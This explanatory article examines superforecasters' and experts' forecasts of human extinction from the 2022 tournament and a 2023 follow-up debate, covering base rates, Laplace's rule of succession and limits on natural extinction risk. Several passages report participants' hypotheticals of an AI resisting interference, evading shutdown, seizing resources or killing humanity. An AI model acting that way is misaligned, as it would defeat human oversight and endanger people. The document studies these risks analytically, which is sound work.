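# Base rates and status-quo priors in superforecasters' reasoning about human extinction

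## What are base rates, and what did superforecasters forecast about extinction?

Superforecasters are generalists who rank among the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about two years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 of them how likely humanity is to go extinct by 2100. Their median forecast was 1% for extinction from any cause and 0.38% for extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI). AI experts in the same study gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI.

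Superforecasters tend to start a forecast from what has happened before, and on extinction the past looks reassuring. Humanity has never died out, civilization has recovered from every war and plague so far, and institutions and technologies have mostly changed slowly. How far those facts justify such low forecasts depends on how much we can infer from past cases about an unprecedented event.

### Who superforecasters are

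The term "superforecaster" comes from four yearly tournaments that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to make the most accurate geopolitical forecasts, and the Good Judgment Project won every year. Its organizers, including the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, recruited thousands of volunteers, who put probabilities on more than 500 events, such as the outcome of Russia's 2012 presidential election. *Superforecasters*, by the Association for Psychological Science, mentions a Brooklyn filmmaker, a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer among the volunteers.

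The agency graded forecasts with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 40% to an event scores 0.16 if it doesn't happen and 0.36 if it does. At the end of each year, the project moved the top 2% of its forecasters, the superforecasters, into elite teams. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, found that the group stayed highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. Their scores didn't move back toward the average the following year, as they should have if luck had put them on the elite teams.

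So the superforecaster label reflects real skill, though of a fairly specific kind. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped design the 2022 study, pointed out that most of the evidence about good forecasting comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%. Extinction forecasts sit far below that range, where Brier scores barely distinguish between forecasts. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% scores about 0.00001, a difference too small to noticeably change a forecaster's average.

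### Base rates and the outside view

A classic illustration of a base rate comes from a textbook project that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s, he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, the team felt it was doing well, and Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take. The guesses clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, whose own guess had been as optimistic as the others, said that roughly 40% had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten, and he judged Kahneman's team to be slightly below average. The team finished eight years later, and the textbook was never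 used.

The teams that Fox remembered are a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. Their 40% failure rate is a base rate, the frequency with which something happened in that set. Forecasting from such a record is called taking the outside view. The two-year guesses came from the inside view, in which a forecaster reasons from the details of the case at hand, here the chapters already written and those still to come. Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate and then adjusting for the particulars of the case. The Good Judgment Project taught its forecasters much the same habit, training them to consider several reference classes before they looked at anything specific to the event (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

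Kahneman attributes the accuracy of Fox's estimate to a fluke, and he recommends the outside view only "if the reference class is properly chosen". The 2022 study shows why that condition matters. Some of its questions concerned natural pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that teams put the historical rate of such events anywhere from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, depending on how far back they looked and which epidemics they counted. With a constant yearly risk *r*, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, a rate of 0.1% gives about 7.5%, and a rate of 0.5% gives about 32%. Both figures are reasonable outside views. Most forecasters then used inside-view reasoning to go below the historical rate they had started from, largely because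 vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance have improved.

An event that has never happened has a base rate of zero. The same forecasters faced this problem with most kinds of biological attack, and argued over whether to count failed attempts and near misses. Human extinction is the extreme case, and because a base rate of zero can't mean the risk is zero, forecasters have to base their estimates on something else.

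### Priors, odds and likelihood ratios

Probability theory has a standard way to combine a starting point with new evidence. The starting point is the prior, the probability someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. It is easiest to work in odds, which divide the probability that a claim is true by the probability that it is false. The evidence enters as a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is a single multiplication:

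new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the textbook example, a 40% chance of failure is odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. If the team's leader moves abroad, and failing teams lose their leaders three times as often as teams that finish (an invented number), the odds of failure become 6 to 3, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. With a prior of 1%, the same evidence changes the odds from 1 to 99 to 3 to 99, and the probability only rises to about 3%. Two people can therefore agree completely on how strong a piece of evidence is and still reach very different probabilities, because they started with very different priors.

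A status-quo prior is a starting assumption that present conditions, or the present pace of change, will continue. It often works well because most years resemble the year before. Forecasters are usually tested on calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 10% happen about one time in ten. Measuring calibration requires many resolved forecasts, but there are none for extinction, and nobody would be alive to score them if it happened.

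### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June through October 2022. Williams counts 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the last two figures, but Hadshar's table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so Williams's split must be right. The superforecasters had either earned the title in the Good Judgment Project or ranked at the top of later short-range tournaments run by Good Judgment Inc, a forecasting company.

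The experts came from universities, industry and think tanks, and worked on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change. Karger calls them a convenience sample. The Forecasting Research Institute advertised, about 500 people applied, and research assistants selected those with real expertise. The institute also recruited through organizations that work on extinction risk, which probably drew in people who already worried about it. Readers discussing the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted the full report's finding that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction is common. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

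Participants made their forecasts in four stages. In the first, they gave forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the institute merged these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants also explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

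Everyone had to answer the long-range questions. In these, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Extinction meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000, so a few groups could survive, but a future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of machines would not count. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten risk from AI also covers that kind of future, so it isn't directly comparable with the XPT numbers.

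Paying forecasters for accuracy is simple when a question resolves soon, and the institute set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. For 2100 it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had tested the method on short-range questions whose answers would become known. They split 1,500 members of the public into three groups. People paid to predict superforecasters' forecasts were about as accurate as people paid according to the actual outcome, and both groups were more accurate than a third with no such incentive. However, the headline forecasts for 2100 are the participants' own beliefs, and Karger says that no payment depended on those.

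People who were better at guessing others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Among the best fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the best fifth of AI experts (only five people), it was 0.24%. Superforecasters guessed others' forecasts better than experts did. Hadshar's explanation is that the two groups were equally good at predicting experts, and superforecasters were better only at predicting superforecasters, a small community whose members talk to one another a lot.

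### The forecasts

These are the median forecasts for 2100. Participants made their last changes on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the forecasts reflect their views at that time. Several newer surveys exist.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% (all fields) |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
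| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) |

The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is equivalent to odds of about 1 to 262, and the AI experts' median of 3% to about 1 to 32. Moving from the first to the second would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about eight. That is a lot for one argument, but several moderately good pieces of independent evidence could together provide it.

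Everyone's estimates of probabilities this small are unreliable. Karger admits that researchers don't yet know how best to elicit them. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the answers on extinction by a factor of about a million. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format probably affected superforecasters and experts less than the public, but how much less is unknown. The ratio between the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts is probably more trustworthy than either number alone, because both groups answered the same questions in the same format.

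Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Geology and astronomy provide something close to a base rate for these risks. No such record exists for nuclear war and AI, and there the experts' estimates were roughly seven or eight times the superforecasters'. The agreement on natural causes suggests that the experts weren't simply inflating every small risk.

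### Three starting points

Low extinction forecasts draw on three facts about the past that are easy to confuse. The first is that humanity has never gone extinct, which is a count of past outcomes. The second is that civilization has been durable, which is evidence about what happens after a disaster begins. A forecaster might expect AI to cause a terrible catastrophe and still doubt that it would kill the last few thousand people. The third is that the world usually changes slowly, which is mainly evidence about timing. Someone who relies only on slow change could think AI is extremely dangerous in the long run and still give a low probability of extinction by 2100.

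Forecasters' statements show traces of the last two. In a 2023 follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people with low and high estimates of AI risk. It described the skeptics, most of them superforecasters, as "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The two sides also disagreed about whether killing every living human would remain difficult for an advanced AI. The timing of the risk in the XPT forecasts is consistent with this. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2050 was 0.03%, so they placed more than nine-tenths of this century's risk after that year, while the AI experts placed more than a third of theirs before it.

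If the past is a fair guide to AI, the superforecasters' low numbers may be well calibrated, and the experts, like Kahneman's team, are absorbed in the details of their own case. But if AI is unlike anything in the reference classes, relying on base rates keeps the superforecasters from updating on evidence that should multiply the odds. The short-range questions haven't settled the disagreement, because the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 that had resolved by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Discussion didn't settle it either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people were looking for evidence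 to confirm what they already believed, which would be a problem for the experts' high numbers as much as for the superforecasters' low ones.

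## What reasons do superforecasters give for low extinction forecasts?

Superforecasters have explained their extinction forecasts at length twice, in the XPT and in the 2023 follow-up study on AI. They appealed to base rates both times, but they relied at least as heavily on other arguments: that killing everyone would be very hard, that many separate things would have to go wrong first, that change takes time, and that people would react to the danger. Some of these arguments depend on the past as much as a base rate does, while others hardly depend on it.

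### What the tournament teams wrote

Each XPT team wrote a rationale summarizing its members' main arguments for high and low forecasts. Team 339 thought perhaps the most common argument for a low forecast of extinction caused by AI was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Tracking down the last survivors would take enormous resources, so an AI would probably have to be aiming at extinction to achieve it. Team 344 noted that it would have to reach about two million people in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in tribes that have no contact with the outside world. Team 343 added that an AI at war with humanity would be fighting only part of it, and would have no more reason to kill remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons. Team 336 expected the major military powers to attack such an AI while it was still trying to take over mines, chip supplies and robot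 factories.

The same reasoning applies to other causes of extinction. Team 338 noted that nuclear weapons or diseases could kill most people in cities and still leave isolated groups alive. Team 342 wrote that humanity could survive the worst possible bioweapon if a single tribe cut itself off completely. Under the tournament's definition, that would still count as extinction unless the tribe had at least 5,000 members.

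These arguments are strongest if the AI has to hunt people down. Living somewhere remote wouldn't protect people from an AI that changes the environment of the whole planet. Members of Team 338 described one that lowers the oxygen level of the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and Team 343 considered one that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold.

Team 341 called human extinction from AI very unlikely on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". It presumably meant how rarely anything has killed a large share of humanity, since the base rate of human extinction is zero on any interpretation.

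Other teams relied on the track record of predictions about AI. Team 340 wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had a history of "extreme optimism" about the speed of progress, and Team 336 gave the futurist Ray Kurzweil as an example. Here the reference class is past forecasts, and the base rate is how often they came true. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who thought AI was underrated, wrote afterward that many of the other superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He found this suspicion understandable in people who followed AI through news headlines, where AI had seemed about 30 years away for 75 years.

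When the teams argued that change would be slow, they mostly cited scientific advances that had not yet been made. Team 340 expected general AI to need at least one paradigm shift and probably a few. Team 336 reported that some members thought progress would depend on research outside computing as well as on better hardware and algorithms.

Members who disagreed sometimes argued from the past too. The tournament asked about the 78 years to 2100, so some members of Team 337 looked at how much data processing had improved over the previous 78 years. They reasoned that even a fraction of that improvement would produce vastly more powerful machines. This is also an outside view, but one in which the status quo is rapid growth. A member of Team 344 pointed out that ten years earlier, most machine-learning researchers would have thought the AI systems of 2022 very unlikely. The same team cited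 another forecasting tournament run by the company Hypermind, in which forecasters had underestimated AI progress on most benchmarks and overestimated it on the one most closely related to safety. Some members of Team 338 answered the argument about remote survivors by saying that advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has thought of yet.

### The adversarial collaboration

The follow-up study, held in April and May 2023, had fewer participants than the XPT and covered only AI risk. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on the eight weeks of debate between 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants.

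All the skeptics had put the risk of human extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had stood out for the quality of their explanations. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field well, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended some of them.

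Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they had to summarize each other's views before looking for questions that might change their minds. The skeptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The skeptics put in far more time than the concerned group.

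The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
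| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |

The institute picked these people because they disagreed, so the gap between their estimates is much larger than the one between typical superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT. The study is more useful for showing how people with very low and very high estimates argue than for measuring how much the two groups typically disagree.

One of its other forecasts tests the argument that killing everyone is hard. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 32%. The skeptics' figure is about eight times their forecast for existential catastrophe, so they seem to believe that many disasters would leave survivors who could recover. But 1% is far below 32%, so most of the disagreement is about whether AI would start killing people on that scale,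 rather than whether it would kill the last few thousand survivors.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much either. At the end, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and both groups described their opponents' case much as the opponents did. Rosenberg and colleagues sort the skeptics' own arguments into six groups:

- Many things would have to go wrong in a short time.
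- Killing everyone is hard.
- Theoretical arguments shouldn't count for too much without real examples.
- There isn't enough evidence that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people.
- Humans will probably solve the problem of controlling AI.
- 2100 is too soon.

The listed reasons don't include humanity's long record of survival. Base rates do appear in the headings for the case for higher forecasts, where both groups listed the difficulty of applying them to something unprecedented.

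### Which claim is extraordinary?

The survival record mattered more when participants decided which side had to prove its case. Rosenberg and colleagues observe that both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on surviving alongside something smarter than they are.

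Skeptics and concerned participants disagree about priors. If both saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten in favor of a catastrophe, a skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, and a concerned participant's from 20% to 71%.

The concerned group also based its prior on past cases. They pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans appeared. One member lowered their forecast during the project after learning more about how often this had happened, so at least one person was using it as a base rate.

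The skeptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments. Much of the debate was about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist interference, because both help with almost any goal. The skeptics accepted that this could happen but wanted to see it happen before giving it much weight. One skeptic, Gus (all names are pseudonyms), had discussed similar thought experiments at college and come away doubtful of them. Another, Blake, said that "reality usually overwhelms theory" except where the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics.

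Stella, a concerned participant, summarized the skeptics' position well: "As a reference class, these types of arguments are often wrong." On this view, distrusting theory is a kind of base-rate reasoning in which the past cases are arguments instead of disasters. The reasoning is loose because it's hard to say which arguments belong in the class or how many of them failed. Blake's example was Y2K, the fear that computers would break down when the year 2000 began. But programmers spent years fixing the problem beforehand, so Y2K may equally be an example of a warning that helped prevent the harm.

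The skeptics' third general belief was that complex processes take a long time. They thought that building a dangerous AI would take longer than people expect, that it would then need time to become misaligned, and that killing everyone would also take a long time. Ash wrote that "it takes longer than people often think to adopt a completely new functionality". Blake cited old technologies that had stayed in use despite predictions that they would disappear, because people were attached to them. James said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

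The skeptics' median forecast was a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. They expected delay mostly after that, between a very capable AI and one that could take over the world. Evidence of rapid technical progress counts less against this view than against the XPT teams' doubts about whether researchers would make the necessary breakthroughs.

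The concerned group replied that AI would change the world too much for base rates to be useful. Pascal thought base rates were "not very helpful" if AI turned out to be as transformative as economic growth of 15% a year would imply. A skeptic can agree and keep relying on base rates, because the skeptics didn't expect AI to be that transformative. They put the chance of world economic growth above 15% in any year before 2070 at 2%, compared with the concerned group's 43%.

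Wesley had a better reply, that "different reference classes point to different priors" and that this should cast doubt on any extremely confident starting point. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the right reference class implies a risk of 0.1%, and 10% sure that it implies 20%. Their overall prior is about 2.1%, roughly twenty times the risk implied by the reference class they favor. Their prior can stay near 0.1% only if they are almost certain they picked the right reference class.

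### Multiplying the steps

The skeptics' most prominent argument is that extinction would require a long chain of events, and long chains of specific events rarely happen. Three of them named it as their biggest disagreement with the other side, and they hardly mention the past in making it. Flint wrote that each step would need "some of the worst possible outcomes". Gus, for example, gave a 15% chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction, and suspected that some other skeptics would find even that too high.

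Teshi, a concerned participant, called this reasoning "default-success". If extinction requires events A, B and C, then

P(extinction) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

and so on for as many steps as there are. The result falls quickly. Eight steps with a probability of 50% each give 0.4%, almost exactly the superforecasters' XPT median for AI extinction. If each step has a probability of 80%, the result is 17%, close to the concerned group's final forecast. Two people can therefore list the same steps, differ only moderately on each one, and end up with very different totals.

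The calculation is valid, but it can easily give too low an answer. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. An AI that can evade every attempt to shut it down is probably also better than today's systems at causing mass death, and someone who estimates the two separately will miss the connection. The list should also include only steps that every route to extinction requires.

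One XPT participant suspected that people who can't really imagine a step in a long list tend to put its probability near 50%. If so, their forecast depends mainly on how many steps they divide the scenario into. Four steps at 50% each give about 6%, and eight give about 0.4%.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps doesn't always produce a tiny number. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate was in the XPT's background material, used the same method for the risk from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith assigned probabilities of 65% to such systems becoming possible and affordable, 80% to strong incentives to build them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 65% to some of them seeking power in ways that do enormous damage. The product of these four is about 14%, and the remaining steps reduced the total to roughly 5%.

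Teshi described the concerned group's reasoning as the opposite, "default-failure", in which humanity survives only if a series of things go right. People have to work out how to control the AI, developers have to use the solution, and governments have to restrain anyone who doesn't. Wesley agreed with Blake that the future could go many ways, but thought that "very few of them leave humans alive". If survival requires eight things and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is only about 17%.

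Both arguments use correct arithmetic, but they make opposite assumptions about what happens when events depart from the list. The skeptics assume that if any one step doesn't happen, humanity survives and life continues roughly as before, while the concerned group assumes that a single failure is enough for AI to take control. Multiplying probabilities can't show which assumption is right. The skeptics' argument contains a status-quo prior because it assumes humanity survives unless a specific series of events prevents it. Someone could reject every base rate for extinction and still make that assumption without noticing.

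### Trust that people will react

Many forecasters also expected people to notice the danger and respond. The more optimistic members of XPT Team 337 thought regulation and control would develop if AI became a risk. Team 344 saw no reason for anyone to put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons, since nuclear warfare has built-in delays that make faster decisions of little use. In the 2023 study, Kim wrote that "Humans will react to growing potential threat", and James argued that AI experts underrate safeguards that are very good but not perfect.

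This argument is mostly inside-view reasoning, because it describes a mechanism that would lower the risk. But Team 339 also made a general point about forecasting, that people tend to underestimate defense when a scenario is very uncertain and has no base rate. If that's true, detailed stories about AI disasters will usually seem more likely than they are, because it's easier to imagine an attack than all the ways people might stop it.

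Other XPT forecasters expected a worse response. Some worried that companies would put profit first, or that the threat would seem too strange to take seriously. Team 336 pointed out that with a sufficiently powerful AI, people might not get many chances to correct a mistake. Expecting people to respond well therefore depends partly on change being slow, since governments and companies need a warning they can recognize and enough time to act on it.

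Of the skeptics' arguments, the concerned group found this one easiest to accept, although events did more to persuade them than the debate did. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a coordinated slowdown of AI research seemed more likely than before. Forecasters can check from year to year whether people are reacting to AI, which is much more informative than another year of human survival, since humanity would survive every year before an extinction anyway.

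### From reasons to numbers

Forecasters' written rationales contain the arguments they considered worth making, which may not be the ones that produced their forecasts. The XPT gave prizes for good rationales, so participants had a reason to write whatever seemed most persuasive. Team summaries also don't show how many members believed each argument or how much it changed their forecasts.

Some participants doubted how carefully others had worked. One said that only about a third of their team joined the discussion, and that one member thought extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another, who put the probability of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many people hadn't wanted to go above the one-in-ten estimate in the background material because they saw it as the most pessimistic respectable answer. These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment, but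 they describe influences on forecasts that wouldn't appear in a rationale.

The 2023 study has stronger evidence that stated reasons don't determine the forecast. Flint and Blake both argued that extinction would take many steps, yet Flint's forecast was 1.1% and Blake's was 0.2%. Across all the skeptics, the highest final forecast was 20,000 times the lowest. Arguments like "killing everyone is hard" are reasons for a low forecast, but a forecaster can hardly use them to choose between 1% and 0.001%.

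The Forecasting Research Institute asks how much of each side's view comes from explicit arguments, how much from worldviews that are hard to put into words, and how much from motives unrelated to evidence. It also noticed possible differences in personality. The skeptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Each side had only 11 people, chosen for their opinions, so neither pattern is good evidence about superforecasters in general.

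The finding that the skeptics were anchored on slow change has similar limits. Rosenberg and colleagues based it on the skeptics' written explanations and calls, and they describe their account of the two worldviews as a set of observations, not a full analysis. They didn't ask the skeptics to forecast again without assuming slow change, so the study can't show how much higher those forecasts would have been.

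## What does humanity's survival so far tell us about future risk?

Humanity's survival so far is some evidence that the yearly risk of extinction is low, because a species facing a high yearly risk probably wouldn't have lasted this long. The best-known rule for turning that evidence into a number gives about a 0.04% chance of extinction by 2100 if the record starts with the first *Homo sapiens*, and about 47% if it starts in 1945.

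### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance, *p*, that the sun fails to rise, and assumed that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the first day. Each sunrise makes high values of *p* less likely, and after *n* sunrises the probability-weighted average of *p* is 1/(*n* + 2). According to Arbital's online explainer *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, Laplace used 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise again.

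The same rule works for disasters, with years in place of days. After *n* years without the event, the chance of getting through the next *m* years as well is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one event is the remainder:

P(at least one event in the next *m* years) = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

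*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, and 74 years remain until 2100. The rule gives 74/200,075, or 0.037%. But for nearly all of that time nobody had technology that could threaten the whole species, so a forecaster might prefer to start the record with the first nuclear weapons in 1945. With that 81-year record, the rule gives 74/156, or 47%.

The superforecasters' median of 1% for extinction from any cause lies between these figures. To get 1% from Laplace's rule in 2022, a forecaster would have needed a record of about 7,700 years, and the risk of extinction didn't change in any obvious way 7,700 years ago. So the median doesn't seem to come from either record alone.

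### Why one rule gives two answers

Part of the problem is the prior in Laplace's rule, which gives an event a 50% chance of happening in the first year, when there is no record at all (*n* = 0). Someone who applied the rule in 1945 would have given humanity a 50% chance of extinction within a year and a 99% chance by now. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises the same objection about nuclear war, which by this rule had a 50% chance of breaking out in 1950, the first full year in which two countries had the bomb. People at the time had good reasons to think the chance was lower, and the rule leaves those reasons out. Two hundred thousand years of survival are enough to outweigh this prior, but 81 years are too few, so most of the 47% still comes from it.

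Humanity's survival since 1945 is evidence against Laplace's prior. Suppose that in 1945 a forecaster had split their belief evenly between Laplace's prior and the view that the risk of extinction was practically zero. Under Laplace's prior, humanity had a 1 in 82 chance of surviving the next 81 years, so its survival favors the other view by a likelihood ratio of 82. The forecaster would now give Laplace's prior a weight of about 1%, and their estimate of extinction by 2100 would be 0.6%, compared with 47% under Laplace's prior alone. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* discusses the biologist's similar version of Laplace's rule, which sets aside some probability that a pattern never breaks.

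Laplace's rule counts trials, but time doesn't come divided into trials, so the estimate also depends on the unit of time chosen. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in their region for ten years. One counts a single quiet decade and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten quiet years and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil solve this by dividing time ever more finely, which gives a chance of *t*/(*T* + *t*) for the next *t* years after *T* quiet ones. This hardly changes the estimates for extinction, which are still 48% from the short record and 0.037% from the long one. They also warn that their formula, like Laplace's rule, does badly when the record is short and there was already good reason to expect a long wait.

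The starting date matters far more than the unit. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting when the event became much more likely, since a building can't collapse before it is built, and averaging the results if several dates seem reasonable. But a plain average of 0.037% and 47% is about 24%, which is still half of the 47% that comes mainly from a bad prior.

The last input is the assumption that *p* never changes. This means treating the 2050s like any decade of the Stone Age if we use the long record, or like the 1950s if we use the short one. Superforecasters don't assume either for AI. Hadshar reports that their median forecast for extinction caused by AI was 0.0001% by 2030, rising to 0.38% by 2100. Taken as one person's forecasts, the medians imply an average risk of about 0.00001% a year until 2030 and 0.007% a year after 2050, more than 500 times as high.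 Someone who expects such an increase could learn little about risk in the second half of the century from even a perfect measurement of today's risk.

### How often nature would wipe us out

The assumption of a constant risk is much more reasonable for asteroids and volcanoes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of time that humans have survived to work out how high the risk from all natural causes could be. This method covers hazards that nobody has thought of, which adding up the risks from known hazards would miss.

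If the yearly extinction rate is a constant *μ*, a species survives *t* years with probability e^(−*μt*). Humans would have an 82% chance of surviving 200,000 years at a rate of 1 in a million, but only about 1 chance in 500 million at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how high the rate would have to be to make humanity's survival ten times or a million times less likely than at a negligible rate of 1 in 100 million.

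| Record of survival | Yearly rate that makes it 10 times less likely | Yearly rate that makes it a million times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern human fossils in Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (older fossils in Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" concludes that the annual rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The calculation only compares how well different rates fit the record, so turning that comparison into a probability requires a prior. But the prior would have to favor high rates very strongly for a rate of 1 in 10,000 to remain plausible.

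Over the 74 years to 2100, a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 adds up to 0.09%, and a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 adds up to 0.5%. Both are upper bounds, so the real risk could be far lower. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.0043% for extinction from natural causes by 2100 equals about 1 in 1.8 million a year, well below both bounds.

Other evidence fits the ceilings, including how long mammal species and earlier human species have typically lasted and the rate at which asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth, which is only about once in six million years. One recent estimate has supervolcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometers happening every 17,000 years, which is more often than the 1 in 87,000 ceiling on extinction, but such eruptions evidently don't always kill everybody. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists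 have found communities in South Africa that thrived both before and after it.

### Why the long record doesn't cover new hazards

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that their ceilings apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. If the risk has varied, the calculation limits only its average over the whole period, which can be low even if the current risk is high. For example, if the risk of extinction had been zero until 1945 and 1% a year since then, the average over 200,000 years would be about 1 in 247,000 a year, well below the ceilings. If the 1% annual risk continued, humanity would have a 52% chance of going extinct by 2100.

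Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, Kennedy's lower figure gives a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year. This is more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the annual risk from all natural causes combined. Humanity's long survival doesn't rule out a risk this high, because earlier humans never faced the possibility of nuclear war.

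Humanity's survival so far still provides some evidence about a new risk when that risk is an old one made worse. Air travel, for example, can carry a natural disease to places it could never have reached before. Anyone who thinks natural diseases now have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction has to believe that modern conditions have made them at least 14 times as dangerous, and perhaps 870 times. The long record provides a starting estimate of the risk, so forecasters can focus on how much has changed. There is no such starting estimate for AI, because earlier humans faced no milder version of it.

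### Setting a prior for something that has never happened

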